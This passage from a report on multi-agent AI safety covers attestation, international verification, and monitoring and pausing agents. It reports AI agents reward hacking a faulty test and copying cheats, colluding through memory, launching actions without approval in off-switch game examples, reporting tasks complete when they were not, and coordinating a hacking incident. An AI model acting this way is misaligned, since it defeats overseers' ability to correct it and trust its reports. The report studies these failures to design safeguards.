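These methods provide evidence about what ran or what happened, but none shows that the agent will cooperate. A's agent could pass every check and still pay A's favourite suppliers first, leaving B's invoices until the account was empty. Otsuka and colleagues point out that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

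Attestation can prove that an agent will cooperate only where the measured program itself makes the cooperative choice. If the published code requires the agent to pay invoices in order of arrival, proof that the code controls the account also proves that the agent will pay in that order. B needs behavioural tests for everything left to the language model. Attestation makes those tests more useful, because B can test one version and then check that A has deployed the same one. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes also attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit the job its owner authorised. That could expose a payment outside the job, but not a permitted payment that A made in bad faith.

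Attestation would fail if the hardware were compromised, because anyone who extracted the signing key could sign false statements. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. This exclusion matters because A is the party under suspicion and may own the machine. If A rented a machine from a cloud company instead, A would not have physical access to it, but B would have to trust the company.

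Tools and data outside the protected area are another weakness. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the attested code showed which outside service the agent called but not which model answered. An honest payment agent will also pay a forged invoice if it cannot recognise the forgery. Zhou proves that if one agent in the middle of a chain cannot be verified, nobody can trace the work of later agents back to a legitimate source. For example, checking the payment agent would show only that it correctly processed whatever an unverified invoice-reading agent sent.

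A could also run a second, undeclared agent. Model weights are easy to copy, and a valid proof about one copy doesn't rule out others. B can reduce this risk by controlling access to the resource instead of searching for agents. If the bank accepts only payments signed with a key that never leaves the attested program, an undeclared agent cannot spend from the account. It could still act against B elsewhere, for example by bidding for the same suppliers.

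Trade secrets limit what A will agree to show. Zhou describes a certificate that lets A prove that its model is on an approved list without revealing which model it is. Checking it takes about 14 milliseconds, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for an ordinary certificate. Sable is less suitable for a private model because its proofs reveal something about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights, and an agent making 10,000 payments a day would produce that many in two days. Even when the secrecy works, it can harm B, because the hidden instructions may tell the agent to pay A's suppliers first.

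### Verification between states

Governments face the same problem, with higher stakes and no court above them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, for example that states can train large models across many small data centres and will use AI for military and intelligence work.

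Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. States could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify, because the devices move around and states will not open them to inspection.

Some leading AI chips already have the protected computing features that attestation needs. Harack and colleagues propose a three-stage scheme that uses them. The inspected state's data centre first produces commitments to its code, model weights and data. The state then sends the real material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, run tests on it and release only the results. Rival companies could use a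 smaller version of the scheme to check an agent's secret instructions.

The chips would be the easiest part of this design, because both states would also have to inspect the hardware, monitor it continuously and defend the neutral site against very capable spies. A second design places new devices in the network to record commitments to all traffic, so it does not rely on the chips' own security features. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices within months, whereas new features on the chips themselves would take years to spread. The network design still needs research into its cost and difficulty at scale. States could run both systems together, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the other.

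The main political obstacle is the conflict between transparency and security, since a state may believe that proving compliance would expose its secrets. The neutral data centre reduces this conflict but does not remove it. Undeclared sites are a separate problem. States can look for them using satellite images, power infrastructure records and intelligence work, but B has no such tools for checking A. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. These proofs would cover only the computation a state chose to submit, so inspectors would still have to look for any computation it left out.

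## Watching agents after deployment and stepping in

Attestation can show that a partner is running the agent that passed an earlier test, but the result may no longer hold. Since the test, the agent may have built up memories and met new partners, and either operator may have changed its model or what it rewards. An operator therefore has to keep watching the agent after deployment and decide in advance under what conditions to retest or stop it.

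### What tests of single agents miss

A test of one agent can also fail from the start to predict how a group will behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient.

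Teams gave up more safety than single agents running the same model. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, so even a good team result on one task may not carry over to another.

Much of the gap arose because agents kept to their assigned part and ignored faults in the whole. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent a written statement of the safety requirements and the authority to fix any part of the system. Agents from different companies have no common manager to appoint such an agent, so their operators would have to agree on which agent to appoint.

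Testers can predict how a group of agents will behave if they measure the agents in realistic surroundings. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied agents deciding whether to share a post. An agent could respond differently when two of its four contacts were sharing the post than when ten of twenty were. Forecasts that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, while forecasts that included it matched the full simulations. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) forecast how far a stubborn minority would shift a group's decisions, using only the group's behaviour without that minority.

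These studies do not show that interaction makes perfectly aligned agents misbehave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises this objection to similar work, none of which established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Unwanted group behaviour has also occurred outside experiments. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents mentioned earlier coordinated without permission, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

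### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible may not be corrigible as a group.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the problem with an example in which two nations' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or shut down. The table shows the payoff to system A.

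| A's choice | B acts | B waits | B shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B is shut down, A prefers to wait, so A would appear corrigible if tested alone. If B acts, A prefers to act too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to wait, and also for both to act, as in a stag hunt. If B will either act or wait, A should wait only when it thinks the chance that B waits is above one third.

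The formal result concerns agents that share one human overseer and receive the same payoff but disagree about what will help. Suppose an agent's estimate of the benefit of acting follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting lets the overseer block a harmful action, but the overseer sometimes makes mistakes. The agent prefers to wait when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how erratic the overseer is. With σ and β both equal to 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

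In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 if run alone and the other's to lose 0.48. Either agent would wait if the other were shut down, because 0.48 is just below 0.5. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are their separate values. When agent 2 launches without asking, agent 1's campaign adds

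(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂).

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384. The variance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls to 0.16. Agent 1 launches too, because waiting might let the manager run only the campaign it distrusts. If neither agent randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without approval.

Individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together, however many there are, if the value of their joint action is the sum of the values of their separate actions. Small departures from that sum can make the group no longer corrigible. For example, an agent that expects to add 0.4 waits, but if acting alongside another agent adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it acts.

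The proofs mostly cover two agents that choose at the same time and cannot communicate, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models. They expect separate overseers to make the problem harder. The model also assumes that agents can override the off switch. A platform could remove that option by withholding the key or permission the action needs. In the cable example, restricting only B would make A wait, if A knew about it. In the advertising example, agent 1 would still launch if the platform restricted only agent 2, so the platform would have to restrict both.

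### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Agents that build on one another's work can copy one another's violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. About 80% of them used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that targeted particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents that wrote such code to pass the faulty test were reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how work is scored.

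In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a file of earlier submissions. Software labelled code in the file as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that had seen a cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when it was removed.

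The effect depended on the model. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may change with the setting.

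Catching cheats was not enough to stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The shared file may have influenced agents by suggesting that the team tolerated cheating and by showing them code that worked. The next table compares four responses, all tested with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Response | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
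|---|---|---|
| A line in the file stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the file, above its own code | 96% | 93% |
| One honest warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |

Timing made a large difference. After the same chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the system had already accepted it.

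Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

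The planted cheater cannot have caused all of the cheating. In a network with 191 other agents, 11% is about 21 agents, more than three times the cheater's six neighbours. Some agents may have started cheating because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the file was empty. Removing the first cheater would leave part of the problem in place, because the faulty test would remain. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so an operator cannot assume that the 11% rate applies to new work.

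### Collusion stored in memory

Agents can carry a violation into their next task. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%.

Cahyono found that behavior also depended on memory in the pairs described earlier, which kept accepting each other's unchecked work after the reward for doing so ended. Deleting both agents' entire memory stopped this, but deleting only part of it often did not, as the next table shows. Each figure is the share of rounds in which both agents still broke the rule after the reward stopped.

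| What both agents lost | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for past decisions | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the agent that kept its memory still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model, while the new agent never did. When the reward continued, collusion between GPT-6 Luna agents returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. If an operator resets only its own agent, the other agent can restart the collusion, so both operators should reset their agents at the same time.

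The other remedy that worked was letting agents send complete logs, which didn't require a monitor to catch a violation first. Collusion may be less persistent in other tasks. In a small repeat with five pairs searching databases, telling GPT-6 Luna agents that the reward had ended cut collusion to 1 round in 25, compared with 56% of rounds in the main experiment.

### Checking messages before they arrive

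Software can stop some violations before they reach another agent. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, an August 2026 study, a program sits between the negotiating agents and handles each message as follows:

1. It compares the message with the fixed rules of the negotiation, for example that nobody may move the deadline or reveal a bid before the auction closes.
2. If the message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error.
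3. If the message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, the program delivers it with a flag.
4. It records the message and what it did with it.

The researchers tested this with two older Llama models. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued its preferred good at 2 points a unit and the other at 1, and they preferred different goods. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they get 400 points together. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the maximum.

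With a fixed message format, all 30 negotiations by each model ended in agreement, at an average of 76% of the maximum for Llama 3.1 8B and 84% for Llama 4 Scout. Adding the checks barely changed these averages, but it made Llama 3.1 8B's results more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 15 points to 8. Llama 4 Scout's standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could be due to chance.

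The same study tested an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 90, 65 and 40. If they all bid honestly, the first wins and pays 65. If the first bid 80 instead, they would still pay 65, but they would lose the item if a rival bid 85. Honest bidding is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do.

Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90, the honest amount, in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was honest in only 1 of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time with both models, so a monitor that checked only who won would have missed the difference. Checking messages against the rules would miss it too, because a bid of 75 is valid. Anyone relying on such an auction should retest it whenever a bidder's model changes.

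The study did not pair different models or measure how much the checks slow a negotiation. The checks also cannot detect manipulation in ordinary language that breaks no fixed rule.

### What to record

Good records let an operator reconstruct a failure and repeat the conditions that produced it. They should cover:

- **Messages and actions,** with the time, the agent and its operator.
- **The resulting state of the system,** such as the battery's meter reading.
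- **The agent's set-up at the time,** including its model, instructions, payoffs, tools and memory.
- **Shared work that the agent read,** and whether the system had labelled it accepted or rejected.
- **Warnings and requests for help,** and what anyone did about them.

An agent's own report is no substitute for checking the system's state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week live trial in which agents sometimes reported tasks complete when the system showed otherwise. Questioning agents can still be useful. In one of Cahyono's small experiments, colluding GPT-6 Luna agents told an auditor the truth about missing logs in all 60 answers, even though their partners lost points as a result.

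A log can be much less useful if it leaves out the set-up. The negotiation researchers recorded their agents' conversations but not the payoffs used in each trial, so they could not score two agreements that their software had missed.

### When to test again

Each trigger in the table below has some experimental support, but the schedule as a whole is a proposal.

| Change | Evidence that it matters | What to test |
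|---|---|---|
| Either operator changes its model | Two models bid very differently in the same auction | The new pairing, including bids or promises as well as outcomes |
| An operator edits the instructions | One sentence about acceptance greatly increased cheating | The old and new wording side by side |
| A partner joins or leaves | Collusion formed again around an agent that kept its memory | Newcomers with existing agents that keep their memories |
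| Rewards or penalties change | Collusion outlived its reward | Copies with their current memories, as well as fresh agents |
| The group grows, or agents gain new contacts | Group size and number of contacts changed collective behaviour | The new size and pattern of contacts |

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that groups developed biases that single models did not have, and that the effect of adding agents was not proportional to the number added. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that larger groups were probably at least as vulnerable as groups of 50.

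Regular tests are also necessary because another operator may change its agent without telling anyone. If the changed agent fails 5% of the time, an operator needs 59 independent test interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. In some of these tests, the operator should plant an accepted violation in the shared records, because Vaid's agents behaved very differently after seeing one.

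### When to pause or call a person

Blocking one message disrupts little, but pausing an agent also stops its useful work. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 interactions a day, of which 10 are violations. A monitor that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 109 alarms, and only 9 are real. Most alarms should therefore go to a person for review. Automatic pauses make more sense for clear violations and for irreversible actions, such as an unusually large payment.

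| Event | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A message breaks a fixed rule | Software returns it to the sender | Tested with two models |
| An agent cheats in shared work | Reverse any acceptance and warn the other agents in chat | Tested |
| The cheat remains visible to others | Remove it from the shared file | Proposed |
| Two agents have colluded | Repair the cause, or reset both memories | Tested on one kind of task |
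| Agents report a faulty rule or test | Tell the group, pause the task and have a person correct it | Telling the group tested; the rest proposed |
| An agent plans an irreversible action | Hold it until a person approves | Proposed |

Telling agents that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a warning alone may not be enough. Vaid also recommends, but did not test, having systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would give honest agents time to warn the others.

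A pause needs a safe default, such as having the battery's controller allow only modest draws until both companies have reviewed the problem. Each company should tell the other's agent about the pause, since an agent that retaliates permanently after a defection might mistake the pause for one. Agents that foresee a pause may rush to act before it, as can happen with trading halts. The companies should therefore rehearse stopping all their agents together, including when one appears ready to act without approval. This rehearsal is a proposal based on the off-switch theory.

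### Sharing records between operators who do not trust each other

Two companies may need to compare logs after a failure without opening all their records to each other. The auction rules in the August 2026 study include a technique that could help, in which bidders commit to a bid before revealing it. The study did not test this part separately, and using it for logs is a further proposal. It would work as follows:

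1. Company A adds a long random number to each log entry and computes the hash of the two together. Without the random number, B could discover a short entry, such as a price, by hashing likely guesses.
2. A sends the hashes to B every hour, and B sends its own to A.
3. If a dispute arises, A reveals the relevant entries and their random numbers.
4. B computes the hashes again. If one does not match, A has changed what it originally recorded.

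The hashes cannot prove that an entry was true or that A recorded everything. The companies can check messages by comparing the sender's log with the recipient's, and power use by reading the meter. Only A has a record of its agent's memory and private instructions, so B would need an auditor trusted by both companies to inspect that record. Before the agents start work, the companies should choose the auditor and agree on how long to keep the logs and which disputes require disclosure, because a company with something to hide has little reason to agree afterwards.
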